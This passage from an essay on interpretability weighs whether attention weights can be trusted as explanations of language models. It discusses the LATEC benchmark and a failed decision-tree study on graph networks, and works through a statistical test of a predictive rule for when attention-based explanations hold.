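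*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* raises a different objection, that ordinary training doesn't make a model support explanations that people add later. Attention weights meet the paper's other requirement, that an explanation be part of the model's computation, but they aren't trained to predict what would happen if an input were missing. On this view, the money for a test programme would be better spent on models whose training does require this. That may be right for new models, but it doesn't help people who have to explain the ones already in use.

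The best reply to these objections is that a programme could look for measurable conditions that predict where attention will pass, and needn't deliver one verdict on attention. Earlier experiments suggest candidate conditions: how similar the encoder's vectors are, whether information can reach the output without going through attention, and how much weight falls on tokens with almost no content. LATEC's results are somewhat encouraging because its rankings of methods were mostly stable across datasets and architectures within one type of data, though they changed a great deal between types.

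Researchers have tried something similar on graph networks, with a discouraging result. Chaszczewicz describes a study that tested explanation methods on ten real datasets and turned the results into a decision tree for choosing a method. When the researchers tried the tree on a new dataset, the best method was one that the tree never recommended, whatever the measure or type of explanation.

Researchers therefore have to test the reply too. They would derive a rule from some tasks, use it to predict whether attention will pass on others, and only then run the experiments. Suppose attention passes on 70% of tasks, so always predicting a pass is right 70% of the time. A rule that was right on 34 of 40 new tasks would be good evidence of a real pattern, because a rule with 70% accuracy would get at least 34 right only about 2% of the time. It would get at least 33 right almost 6% of the time.

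Even the successful rule would be wrong on six tasks out of 40. A hospital that relied on attention maps would still have to test its own classifier, but developers could use the rule to decide which models are worth testing.
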